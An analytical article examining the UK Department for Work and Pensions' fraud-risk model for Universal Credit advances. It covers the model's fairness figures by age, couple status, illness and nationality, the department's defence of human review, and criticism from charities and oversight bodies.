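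A lower threshold for couples might be defensible if fraudulent advances to couples cost more. The maximum advance depends on the claimant's estimated payment, which is usually larger for a couple. But the department doesn't offer this justification, and the model it describes estimates the probability of fraud, not the expected loss.

The department also calls the results for illness good. The model flags people who reported an illness about a third as often as other people, and its flags are correct about half as often for this group as for others. A common threshold could easily produce this pattern if fraud is rarer in the group. That threshold could be no higher than the group's hit rate, which is a looser limit than the one implied by the couples' figures. But a lower threshold for people who reported an illness could also produce the pattern.

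Both ratios are higher for the youngest claimants, which the department again considers good. If the hit rate for ages 35–44 is 20%, the share of requests the model flags by mistake is about 1.6 times as high for ages 16–24 as for ages 35–44. This may be an acceptable result of using one threshold for everyone, but legitimate young claimants still face more checks.

### Figures that would settle the question

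The most useful unpublished figures are the refusal rates for each group's requests near the threshold. The department has the scores, and reviewers already judge cases without knowing them, so it could easily sample requests at the threshold. The model scores almost a million requests a year, and the department would need only about 420 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between risks of 4% and 1%, as in the couples example.

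Breaking down the results of the existing random sample by group would give approximate base rates and false-positive rates, although the sample might contain too few people from small groups. For example, a random sample of 10,000 requests would include only about ten from people aged 66 and over.

Schofield told MPs that the department has no formal random enquiry programme to measure how many requests for advances are fraudulent. The random sample could still exist but be too small, or reviewed too lightly, for official fraud statistics. The difference between such a sample and a formal programme matters because the department relies on the sample when it says the model is three times as effective as random checks.

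Publishing the actual flag rates and hit rates would also be useful, because readers can't tell from ratios alone whether the 0.58 for ages 55–65 means a hit rate of 40% compared with about 70%, or 6% compared with about 10%. Independently rechecking some refusals and approvals would show whether reviewers are equally accurate for different groups.

Publishing refusal rates near the threshold would help criminals fill out the form less than the department already has by revealing that people who report an illness are much less likely to be flagged. There is still a reasonable argument against publishing everything about a fraud model, because criminals who knew exactly which details lower a score could put them in their applications.

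The department could assess only a few characteristics, and age is the only one of them that British equality law protects. Claimants can answer voluntary questions about other characteristics, but fewer than 70% of those flagged as high-risk did so, which is below the department's minimum for analysis. The department warns that its figures for nationality, couples and illness can't be used as substitutes for figures on race, marriage or disability. It also analysed each characteristic separately, so some of the age differences may be differences between couples and single people. For instance, many claimants aged 66 and over qualify only because they have a younger partner.

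### The department's defence

The department concludes that there are "minimal concerns of discrimination", but acknowledges that the model isn't working as well as it expected for some age groups. It promises to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. Its main defence is that a person always makes the decision. It adds that advances the model flags and a reviewer approves are delayed by a median of one day, compared with same-day payment for those that no fraud control flags. It argues that the alternative, checking every request, would inconvenience far more legitimate claimants.

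The short delay is a good argument for checking people on fairly weak evidence, because a mistaken check that holds up an advance for a day does much less harm than a wrongful refusal. But a median is little guide to the longest delays, and even a day can matter to someone with no money for food. Human review doesn't justify different thresholds for different groups. It protects legitimate claimants from refusal if reviewers are accurate, but only after the model's flags have determined whose advances are delayed.

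The model's direct savings are small. Schofield put them at less than £5 million over three years, and Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* gives a figure of £4.4 million. The department also says the model helped to more than halve estimated fraud in advances. But its estimates are imprecise, ranging from £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and from zero to £60 million for 2024–25, and Schofield attributes the larger indirect savings to improved controls overall. The department hasn't disclosed what the model cost, according to Trendall.

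### The dispute over the model

The department released an earlier fairness analysis only after a freedom-of-information request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and the department's conclusion that there were "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* went further, saying the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. It also reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. In response to the committee, the department agreed to publish its analysis of bias.

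The 2024–25 figures support the concern about older people, but not a general claim that the model flags sick or disabled people more often, because it flagged people with a reported illness much less often than other people. However, reported illness isn't the same as legal disability, and the model may still apply a lower threshold to people with a reported illness, since their hit rate was lower.

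Big Brother Watch calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and wants the government to stop using any tool with unexplained disparities. Some of the disparities it lists could arise without bias, since groups with different base rates usually have different flag rates. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether they did, and Big Brother Watch reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

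Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. In evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, Amnesty International warned that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" because it lacks data on race and gender. This overstates the difficulty a little, because the department could invite a random sample of claimants to give these details for research and keep their answers from the people deciding their claims. Some people would refuse, but the results could still be better than none.

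The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of European citizens who settled in Britain before it left the EU's single market, examined concerns that the model discriminated by nationality. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), which the IMA published on August 6, records its decision to take no further action. After a site visit and discussions of classified information, the IMA was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor, and concluded that the model doesn't put European citizens with protected rights at increased risk of disadvantage.

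The first finding addresses a concern about disparate treatment, but a model can give one nationality inflated scores even without data on nationality. The second finding is harder to reconcile with the published referral ratio of 2.27. That ratio covers all non-UK nationals, so the figure for European citizens alone may be lower, and the IMA may have seen evidence that it is. The evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check this.

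### Since the 2025 assessment

The department doesn't appear to have published a fairness assessment for 2025–26, so there are no public figures by group showing whether retraining has helped. In April 2026, Trendall reported that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) concerns that assessment. The department sent the letter to the Public Accounts Committee on July 10, and Parliament published it on September 3.

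In October, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share of the referrals had been upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic (Spencer and Greenwood, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, gave no rates and said that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model refers requests to staff who decide whether to pay them, which the department evidently doesn't count as a fraud investigation. Her answer may be accurate on that definition, but it left out the model most relevant to the question.

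UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes the department's pilots of models similar to the advances model for other parts of Universal Credit, including self-employment and housing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on November 19 that the department is testing a new model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether claims are correct. Staff still make all the decisions. According to Big Brother Watch, the department expects to have reviewed more than two million recipients by the end of the decade. One man told the group that the department's demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain".

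The new model will need its own definition of a hit, because a review can uncover an honest mistake as well as fraud. The best threshold may also differ. Gathering documents for a review can be a much greater burden than waiting a day for an advance, which is a reason to require stronger evidence. But an error in a continuing claim can cost the department money every month until someone finds it.
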